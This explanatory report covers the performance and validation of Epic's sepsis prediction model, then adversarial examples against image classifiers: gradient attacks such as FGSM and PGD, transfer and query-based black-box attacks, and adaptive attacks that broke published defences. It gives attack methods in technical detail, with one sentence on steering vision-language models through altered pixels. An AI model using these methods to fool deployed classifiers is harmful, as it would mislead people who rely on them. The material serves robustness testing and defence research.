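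In a statement that Jercich quotes, Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold. Epic said this would suit a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, but ward doctors and nurses would need a higher threshold. A higher threshold would reduce false alerts, but the model already missed 67% of cases and would then miss more. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUC of 0.63, because the AUC doesn't depend on it.

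Epic also pointed to 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. These patients are the study's strongest evidence in favour of the model, because the alert could have changed their treatment. To find them, hospital staff would have had to respond to 6,971 alerts, or about 38 per patient found.

The alert also performed poorly outside Michigan. The meta-analysis pooled three studies with 922,754 patients or encounters in total and found an average AUC of 0.65. Sampling error explained only 0.3% of the variation between results (a heterogeneity index of 99.7%), so the average is a poor guide to how well the alert will work at another hospital.

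### Different definitions and different patients

Epic's figures and Michigan's differ partly because the two groups defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US public health authorities and Medicare. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and had little clinical meaning.

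Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, evaluated a later version of Epic's model on 198,494 encounters under three established definitions of sepsis. The patients and the model's scores were the same under each definition, but the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. The definition with the highest AUC did not give the best precision, so a developer could choose the definition and measure that make its model look best without reporting anything false.

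Patients also differ between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of nine hospitals, in which the original model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

### When the inputs contain the doctor's suspicion

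Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon, orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics, and the patient meets the formal criteria at two o'clock. A model that uses antibiotics as an input will raise its score at noon and appear to have predicted sepsis two hours early, even though the doctor already suspected it. This is called label leakage, which occurs when the inputs contain information that exists only because somebody has already recognised the outcome. The original Epic model used antibiotics as an input.

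Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. They took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, then moved that time earlier. The earliest cut-off was before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors use to check for sepsis.

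| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, an order came before the patient met the criteria. The model did no better than guessing when judged only on its scores from before any order, which is when an alert would have been most useful.

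To check whether any model would do worse early in a stay, when the record contains less data, the researchers built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they moved the cut-off from the criteria to the first order, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Leakage probably accounts for some of the difference between the two drops, but much of the decline occurs without it.

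An Epic spokesperson responded in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles* that several organisations had published evidence of better patient outcomes with the model. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*, the company cites MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, where patients with sepsis in the emergency department received antibiotics almost an hour faster. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no such improvement. An alert may still help if it makes staff act sooner on a suspicion, but measuring that benefit requires comparing patients treated with and without the alerts, because an AUC does not measure it.

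### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. It replaces the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Hospitals can tune it on their own records. It also uses the international Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, which Epic said did not exist when it developed its first model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review).

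In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each tuned it first. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
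| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic patients left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The original model, which ran in the background on the same patients, had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a precision between 7% and 14%. The new model was better at every site and threshold. Its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop at their hospitals, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. Using orders for cultures and antibiotics as the cutoff made no difference there under the Sepsis-3 definition.

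The last row of the table qualifies the 60%. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour when no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who became septic within that hour. At Michigan, 60% of the remaining cases is about 42% of all cases.

The precision figures count each patient once, however many scores the model computes. If every score above the threshold counts separately, and is correct only when sepsis follows within four hours, precision falls to between 2% and 4%. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises the many validations that count only per patient. Unless the hospital silences repeat alerts, the precision nurses experience will be closer to this lower range.

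As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new model and that more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Testing before and after a hospital switches it on

Each hospital should validate the model on its own patients before relying on it. As the table shows, a threshold of 37 catches 60% of the cases at Emory, but it would catch fewer at Michigan, where catching 60% takes a threshold of 14. Small hospitals may have too few cases for a precise answer. The two smallest hospitals in the study by Dutta and colleagues had a combined 102 Sepsis-3 cases in almost six months, which would put a margin of about 9.5 points on either side of a measured sensitivity of 60%. Local validation also carries over any fault in the definition of sepsis. Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis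 went untreated is counted as not having it. Local validation doesn't determine how early an alert has to come, either. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians who read descriptions of real cases would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset.

A hospital can also run the model silently, storing the scores without showing them to anyone. Dutta and colleagues did this at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, after training the model on about 250,000 earlier encounters. Silent running avoids a problem with live alerts, which can make themselves look correct because a doctor who sees one may order a culture and antibiotics, and these orders help the patient meet the Sepsis-3 criteria. Wong and colleagues could not test silently because their hospitals already depended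 on sepsis alerts, but they found that the share of patients with sepsis stayed at its earlier level, which makes a large distortion less likely. A silent test cannot show whether staff will act on the alerts, start to ignore them or treat patients any better because of them.

Once the model is in use, the hospital has to keep checking it. Inputs and alert counts are available immediately, but true outcomes arrive late and may require a review of records. When Covid-19 arrived, alerts jumped at 24 US hospitals even though they had fewer patients, Michigan Medicine reports. A daily count of alerts would have shown the jump within days, but not whether the model had become less accurate or the patients had become sicker. The hospital needs outcomes to detect a loss of calibration, like that seen in image classifiers, or a change in how the inputs relate to sepsis when the inputs themselves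 look the same. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC each week and found no decline, but over a period of less than six months.

The hospital should also decide in advance what result would make it withdraw the model, because staff may come to depend on an alert that no longer works. The limit is hard to choose. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work that suggested a precision of 60% as a reasonable compromise, but even the revised model reached only 26% at its best site. A much lower precision may be acceptable if an alert only prompts a nurse to take a second look than if it triggers antibiotics. A limit on average performance can also miss a failure in one ward or group of patients.

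### Legal duties in the EU and the United States

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes some of these tests a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, and the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy. The article also requires measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate. Article 72 requires the provider, usually the company that sells the system, to collect and analyse data on its performance while it is in use. Neither article sets a numerical minimum for accuracy or requires a test at every hospital, so a provider could in good faith declare an accuracy figure from three hospitals that does not hold at a fourth.

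These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The later date is meant for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, but the law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions. The agency's 2022 guidance treated programs that analyse patient data to warn of sepsis as devices. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers plan how to monitor performance after sale, and in September 2025 the agency asked for public comment on how to measure that performance in real use. In January 2026, it revised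 its guidance on decision-support software and relaxed oversight of some products. FDA guidance describes the agency's current thinking and does not bind manufacturers.

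## Images altered slightly to change a classifier's answer

An image classifier can lose nearly all its accuracy on its own test set if someone first alters each image so slightly that people can hardly see the change. Two groups described this weakness in 2013.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) describes an attack on a classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s by adding up weighted pixel values. A program altered an image of a 3 in small steps, each in the direction that lowered the classifier's score for "3" fastest. The classifier then reliably labelled the image a 7, although it only weakly resembled one.

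Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep networks. For an image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l of their choice, they looked for the smallest change r that produced this label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The exact solution is hard to compute for a neural network, so the researchers minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for label l. They found such a change for every image and network they tried. AlexNet labelled a random selection of altered photographs "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

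The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, labelled a photograph "panda" with a confidence score of 57.7%. The researchers then shifted each input value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet labelled the altered photograph "gibbon" with a confidence score of 99.3%, although the two photographs look the same to a person.

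### One step along the gradient

The attack on the panda uses the same calculation as training. A loss J(θ, x, y) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on an input x whose right answer is y. During training, the computer works out how the loss changes with each parameter and adjusts the parameters to lower it. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and works out how the loss changes with each input value. These rates of change form the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ. For a small change η to the input,

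J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ ηᵢ · ∂J/∂xᵢ

Suppose the threat model allows the attacker to change each input value by at most ε, the perturbation budget. The set A(x) of permitted versions then contains every image within ε of the original in every value. To raise the approximate loss as far as possible, the attacker shifts each value by the full ε, upwards where its derivative is positive and downwards where it is negative:

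x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient per image, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had to solve an optimisation problem for each one. The table gives the results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. Maxout networks are a type of neural network.

| Classifier and data | ε | Error on altered images | Mean confidence in wrong answers |
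|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A shift of 0.25 is visible on MNIST, unlike the change to the panda, but people can still read the digits easily because they are essentially black and white.

### How small changes add up

A linear classifier shows why such small shifts are enough. Suppose it has 3,072 inputs, the number in a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05. The classifier computes a score z = w·x + b and a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so an image with z = 2.0 gets a confidence of 88%.

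With ε = 8/255, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each shift moves the score by only 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 0.0016, but all of them move it in the same direction:

3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 4.8

The score drops from 2.0 to −2.8, so the classifier goes from 88% confidence in the original answer to about 94% confidence in the other one. A budget of about 3.3/255 would have been enough to bring the score to zero.

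Now let a coin flip decide the direction of each shift. Most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by

√3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 0.09

which leaves the confidence between about 87% and 89%. A coordinated change is therefore √3,072 ≈ 55 times as effective as a typical random one of the same size. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that coin flips lower the score by 2.0 is below 1 in 10¹¹⁴. A tester who adds random noise to images will practically never hit on the harmful combination, and would wrongly conclude that the classifier is safe from changes of this size.

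Experiments on real networks also show that coordinated changes cause more errors than random noise. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to digits that people could hardly read them, classification accuracy was still 51%. Coordinated changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced it to 0%. Training on images with random noise hardly helps against coordinated changes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with a random shift of +ε or −ε in each pixel, and its error under the fast gradient sign method was 86.2%, compared with 89.4% when trained without the noise.

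### Many small steps

For a linear classifier, the fast gradient sign method finds the most damaging change within the budget. In a deep network, the gradient varies from point to point, so a direction computed at the original image may work poorly a short distance away. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites an ImageNet test in which the error rate caused by the method stayed between about 63% and 69% even as the budget, ε, increased 16-fold from 2 to 32.

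Projected gradient descent uses the budget better by recomputing the gradient after each small step. *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of attacks, sets it out in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, had made standard:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each input value. This gives the starting point x₀.
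2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point xₜ, and move each value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Reset any value that is now more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection, written Π.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In one formula, steps 2 and 3 are

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)) )

A pixel might have an original brightness of 100, a budget of 8 and a step of 2. If it starts at 103 and the gradient is positive three times in a row, it moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection reduces to 108. If the gradient then turns negative because other pixels have changed, the pixel drops to 106. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step from the original image, would have left this pixel at 108.

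The method can get stuck at a point where no small step raises the loss, even though another allowed image has a higher loss. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different images, but their final losses were nearly the same. The researchers conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better, but concede that the search may miss isolated points with a far higher loss.

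An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer lowers the loss for that answer instead of raising the loss for the right one. The same calculation applies to vision-language models, which take an image and text and write a reply. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can use the gradient to find which pixel changes make a chosen sentence more probable.

### Attacks without access to the model

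Computing a gradient requires the model's parameters, which companies often keep secret. Secrecy gives limited protection because adversarial examples transfer, so an image altered to mislead one model often misleads another. Szegedy and colleagues measured this on three networks trained on MNIST. Networks A and B learned from the same 30,000 digits but had layers of different sizes. Network C had the same layers as A but learned from 30,000 other digits. The researchers altered test images to mislead A and tested all three networks on them.

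| Test images | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Random noise of size 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Altered to mislead A, average size 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Altered to mislead A, enlarged to size 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |

The smallest change that misleads classifier A rarely misleads classifier C. The same change enlarged by about 60%, from 0.062 to 0.1, misled C on 43% of the images, although C shared no training data with A. An attacker who cannot see the target classifier can therefore partly compensate by making a larger change.

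The attacker also needs a model to compute gradients on, known as a surrogate. Biggio and colleagues attacked a detector of malicious PDF files using surrogates trained on only 100 samples, which they had labelled by querying the detector. These attacks succeeded only slightly less often than attacks with full knowledge of the detector. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, points out that a surrogate also helps against models that have no usable gradient, such as decision trees.

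Other attacks only query the target. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) distinguishes attackers who see the model's scores from those who see only its final answer. An attacker who sees the scores can estimate the gradient by changing one input value at a time and measuring how the score changes. For a CIFAR-10 image, this simple method takes 3,073 queries per gradient, one for the original and one for each changed value. An attacker who sees only the answer can start from a picture that already gets the wrong label and move it towards the original in small steps, keeping each step only if the label is still wrong. A service can make such attacks harder by limiting the number of queries, but that doesn't stop an image prepared entirely on a surrogate.

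### Why such inputs exist

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets in the space of possible images. These pockets would be so rare that a test set almost never contains an image from one, yet so densely scattered that one lies near every image, as a rational number lies near every real number. This fits the models' good test scores but not the transfer of adversarial examples between models, because there would be no reason for two separately trained networks to share the same pockets.

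Goodfellow and colleagues instead proposed that local linearity causes these errors. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train, so the arithmetic of the linear classifier approximately applies to them. The researchers showed that one step along the gradient is usually enough to change the classifier's answer. They also found that the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε as they moved an image in that direction, which suggests that such images occupy broad regions rather than small pockets.

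Linearity could also explain transfer, because models trained on the same task learn similar weights. When a maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The rate was 54.3% for the maxout network and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only to inputs close to certain learned points. According to the paper, this hypothesis doesn't explain all of the shared mistakes.

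Linearity explains how small changes to thousands of pixels add up, but the useful signal adds up over those pixels too. If a linear classifier relied only on large, visible differences, it would be hard to change its answer with tiny changes to the image. A full explanation must also show why trained models give so much weight to faint patterns, or why they would be vulnerable regardless of what they learned.

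High-dimensional geometry can explain how a classifier that is right on 99% of random inputs can still have an error close to most of them. Suppose that the inputs follow a normal distribution and the classifier is wrong on 1% of them. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least half of all inputs then lie within 2.33 standard deviations of an error, whatever the shape of the error region and however many dimensions there are. That distance is small in 3,072 dimensions, where a typical input lies about 55 standard deviations from the centre. An attacker who spreads the change evenly has to move each input value by only about 0.04 standard deviations.

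Photographs do not follow a normal distribution, however, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. The argument also doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it would apply to people too if they made errors at the same rate, yet changes of this size do not visibly alter a picture for them. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) summarises a recent geometric proposal by Salvatore and colleagues that does distinguish people from networks. It holds that the set of inputs a network confidently assigns to a concept can have far more dimensions than the set people would assign to it. An attacker could then change an image in many directions that take it out of the human category but keep it in the network's.

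### Predictive patterns that people do not use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the right label but are so faint that people don't use them and a small change can reverse them. Training favors any pattern that improves accuracy, so a classifier learns non-robust features along with visible ones such as ears and wheels.

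Their relabelling experiment tests this in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Alter each training image slightly until this classifier assigns it to a chosen wrong class. A picture of a dog, for example, still looks like a dog, but the classifier answers "cat".
3. Replace the image's label with the wrong class, so that the dog now counts as a cat.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on these images and labels, then test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

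To a person, all the images in the new training set look mislabelled. The second classifier, trained on them, still generalised to the ordinary test images, so the alterations must have carried information that predicts the real classes and were not just meaningless quirks of the first classifier.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers chose the wrong class at random, which made the visible content useless for predicting the new label. In a harder version, the wrong class depended on the original one, so every dog, for example, was labelled a cat. A classifier that relied on visible shapes would then learn to call dogs cats and fail on the ordinary test. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reports, from a repeat of the experiment, that classifiers can learn non-robust features even from this second training set.

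These results make non-robust features the best-supported answer to the question that linearity leaves open. Such features also explain transfer, because two classifiers that learn from similar photographs will find the same faint patterns. But the experiment shows only that many adversarial changes carry predictive information, not that all do. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some changes, which it calls adversarial bugs, exploit flaws in one particular set of weights and no feature of the data. Both kinds could occur in the same network.

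### Whether robust models categorise as people do

If classifiers go wrong because they use patterns that people ignore, a classifier that resists small changes might judge images more like people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four leading ImageNet classifiers trained on adversarial examples with changes limited to 4/255. The most robust classified 79.7% of ordinary images correctly, and 62.3% under a standard suite of attacks.

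The researchers used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of the four classifiers confidently disagreed, for instance about whether a picture showed a lion or a race car. The search adjusted the generator's settings using only the classifiers' outputs, without gradients. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

On pictures designed to make two models disagree, each of the four classifiers agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' low figures are partly a result of the design, because two classifiers that always give opposite answers must average 50% agreement with people. But the design did not force all four to score near 50%, since one could have agreed with people far more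 often than the others.

It is fairer to compare people with classifiers that the pictures were not designed to target. On the same pictures, 17 other robust models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, the more robust models were not detectably closer to people.

The study did not include ordinary classifiers, so it does not contradict earlier findings that robust training brings models somewhat closer to human vision. In one such experiment, which Reznik and colleagues cite, people tended to choose the robust model's answer when it differed from an ordinary model's. Robust training controls a model's answers only within a small distance of natural images. Further away, the boundary between two categories can run almost anywhere without lowering robust accuracy.

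### Confidence scores under attack

Rejecting low-confidence answers fails to catch altered images like the panda, where the attack raised the classifier's confidence from 57.7% to 99.3%. Confidence depends on the input values, which the attacker controls, and the attacker can use the same gradient to change the answer and raise confidence in the new one. In the linear example, doubling the budget to 16/255 moves the score from 2.0 to about −7.6, and the classifier gives the wrong answer with 99.95% confidence.

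Attackers have good reason to aim for high-confidence scores. Biggio and colleagues note that a defender can stop an input that barely crosses the decision boundary by moving the threshold slightly, so a sensible attacker goes well past the boundary. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) proposes using high-confidence adversarial examples to test whether an attack transfers to another model. Rejecting inputs with unusually high scores would not work, because many ordinary images receive them and the attacker can stop at any level that looks normal.

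A classifier can be highly confident about an image that shows nothing recognisable. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a maxout network 10,000 images of random noise. The network assigned a probability above 50% to some digit for 98.35% of them, and its average confidence in those answers was 92.8%.

By contrast, a shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the digits altered by the fast gradient sign method, but its average confidence in the wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered test images. A user could have discarded nearly all of these mistakes by rejecting low-confidence answers. However, RBF networks do not generalise well to new images, and deeper versions that could resist the attack had high error even on their training data.

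Ensembles, which gave the most reliable confidence scores on blurred and otherwise distorted images, offer little protection against these attacks. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks tested by Goodfellow and colleagues misclassified 91.1% of the digits when the attack targeted all twelve networks together, and 87.9% when it targeted only one.

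## Defences for image classifiers that failed under stronger attacks

Researchers have proposed many defences against adversarial examples, usually after measuring high robust accuracy under the attacks known at the time. Four studies from 2016 to 2020, all co-written by Nicholas Carlini, tested 33 of these defences against stronger attacks and broke or weakened 31. The two that held up both train the classifier on altered images. Many of the 31 disrupted the attacker's calculations without making the classifier much harder to fool.

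### How defensive distillation hid the gradient

Defensive distillation was one of the most promising early defences. In its inventors' tests, it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Two of the inventors then reported that it also stopped the fast gradient sign method (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*).

The defence divides a network's raw scores by a temperature T, as temperature scaling does, but already during training. It has four steps:

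1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Use this network to relabel the training images with a probability for every class instead of the single right answer.
3. Train a second network of the same size on the new labels, again at T = 100.
4. Use the second network at T = 1.

The second network learns very large raw scores to match its labels despite the division by 100. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the average total size of these scores rose from 5.8 to 482. At T = 1, the network no longer divides the scores by 100, so softmax gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1 and all others almost exactly 0.

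The linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, which gave an image a score of 2.0 and a confidence p of 88%, shows why this stops an attack. Its loss is −ln p, which changes with input value i, whose weight is wᵢ, at the rate

∂J/∂xᵢ = −(1 − p) · wᵢ

Here 1 − p is about 0.12, so the attacker can compute the gradient. Multiplying all the weights and the constant term b by 100 raises the score to 200 and reduces 1 − p to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the gradient as exactly zero. Because the sign of zero is zero, the fast gradient sign method leaves every pixel unchanged, and the tester records a failed attack.

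But the enlarged classifier gives the same answer as the original for every image, because multiplying a score by 100 never changes its sign. A shift of about 3.3/255 in each value still brings the score to zero. The two classifiers are equally easy to fool, and only their measured robust accuracy differs.

An attacker can restore the gradient by dividing the raw scores by T again, or by working with the raw scores directly. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the scores by T, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and fooled a distilled network on 96.4% of handwritten digits. The new attacks in their longer paper succeeded on 100% of the images. On CIFAR-10, the changes to the images had to be nearly twice as large as for an ordinary network, but were still fewer than three of the 255 brightness steps per value.

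Dividing by T restored the gradient, but the fast gradient sign method still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. A tester who had found and repaired the fault but tried only this attack would still have declared the network robust.

### Detectors of altered images

Because classifying altered images correctly had proved hard, some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them.

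One detector adds an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a network that recognises the ten digits, and trains the network to put altered images in that class. It caught 98.5% of attacks by someone unaware of it. An attacker who knew about the detector avoided the eleventh class by aiming for a particular wrong digit. This attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average than the unaware attacker's. On CIFAR-10, the method did badly even against an unaware attacker, since catching 70% of the altered images meant rejecting 40% of the ordinary ones.

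Another detector runs the network many times with dropout and rejects an image if the answers vary too much. It caught 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10 when the attacker didn't know about it. It still caught 60% of the images in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it. They traced the failure to their own loss function, whose values varied too widely in size for the search to work. They then took several random versions of the network, held them fixed, and searched for a change to the image that fooled all of them at once. This succeeded 98% of the time.

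Of the ten detectors, five added no robustness against an attacker who knew about them, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. Only the dropout detector was judged "not completely broken". It forced an attacker to make changes about five times as large on CIFAR-10, although people still could not see them. A method based on how close an image lies to the training examples did best on digits but was useless on CIFAR-10, so results on digits alone are weak evidence of how a detector will perform on photographs.

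### Three ways to lose a gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that were claimed, without proof, to be robust against white-box attackers. Seven of them depended on hiding the gradient, in three ways. Some contained steps that have no useful derivative. Others added randomness, so that a gradient computed for one random draw was wrong for the next. A third group passed the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrank to almost zero or became extremely large.

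Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the rising column of a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value from 0.66 to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, so the derivative is zero, but raising it from 0.69 to 0.71 switches another digit to one. Athalye and colleagues ran each image through the real encoding to get the network's output, then replaced the jumps with smooth slopes to compute the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong, but following it over many steps can still produce an adversarial example.

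Against defences that used randomness, the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws. One such defence resized and padded each image at random, and its inventors had called an attack on a larger set of random patterns "computationally impossible". Averaging over the patterns reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero.

| Defence | Robust accuracy its inventors reported | Under the new attack |
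|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the image from clean patches and similar transformations, ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with an image generator, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Athalye and colleagues count six of the seven as completely broken. The seventh, Defense-GAN, was still 55% accurate under attack. The two defences that did not hide their gradients were both forms of adversarial training, or training on altered images with their correct labels. They were 47% and 15% accurate under attack, about what their inventors had claimed.

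### Defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

By 2020, nearly every paper on a new defence included an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, checked whether these attacks were strong enough. They picked thirteen defences from leading conferences to illustrate different ideas and substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. They report every defence they picked, so they did not leave out attacks that failed. But they did not pick the defences at random, so their result does not estimate how often published defences fail.

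One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the k largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values survive, which makes the loss jump. The gradient gives the slope between jumps but doesn't show how the loss changes across them. The inventors intended this effect, and combined with adversarial training the defence appeared to keep 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step of their attack. Accuracy fell to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves alone.

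Another defence adds random noise to each image and rejects the image if the network's raw scores change in an unusual way. Its inventors reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Standard attacks are easy to catch because some stop right at the boundary between two classes, where a little noise changes the answer, while others continue until the network is abnormally confident. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its raw scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The defence then caught 17% of the images, and none once the attack also accounted for the noise.

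A gradient can also disappear by accident. One of the thirteen defences ended by computing log(exp(y)), which mathematically equals y. On a computer, this redundant step made the gradients unreliable, and removing it was enough to break the defence.

Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the inventors of all thirteen defences. Twelve teams accepted that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth did not reply.

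### Rules for a credible test

A credible test starts with a claim that someone could disprove. Athalye and colleagues give the example of 90% accuracy against white-box attackers who can change each pixel by at most 0.031. The attacker should know the finished defence in full, and if the inventors change it afterwards, they need to test it against a new attack. Limiting the attacker's computing time is not a defence, because a model that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second.

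The attack must also run long enough. The original evaluation of k-Winners-Take-All used 20 to 40 steps and no restarts from new random starting points. Athalye and colleagues ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps. According to Tramèr and colleagues, restarts can often lower accuracy by 10% or more.

When testers try several attacks, they should count an image as safe only if every attack fails on it. Suppose two attacks each reduce a model's accuracy to 60%. If they succeed on different images, with no overlap, an attacker who can use both reduces its accuracy to 20%.

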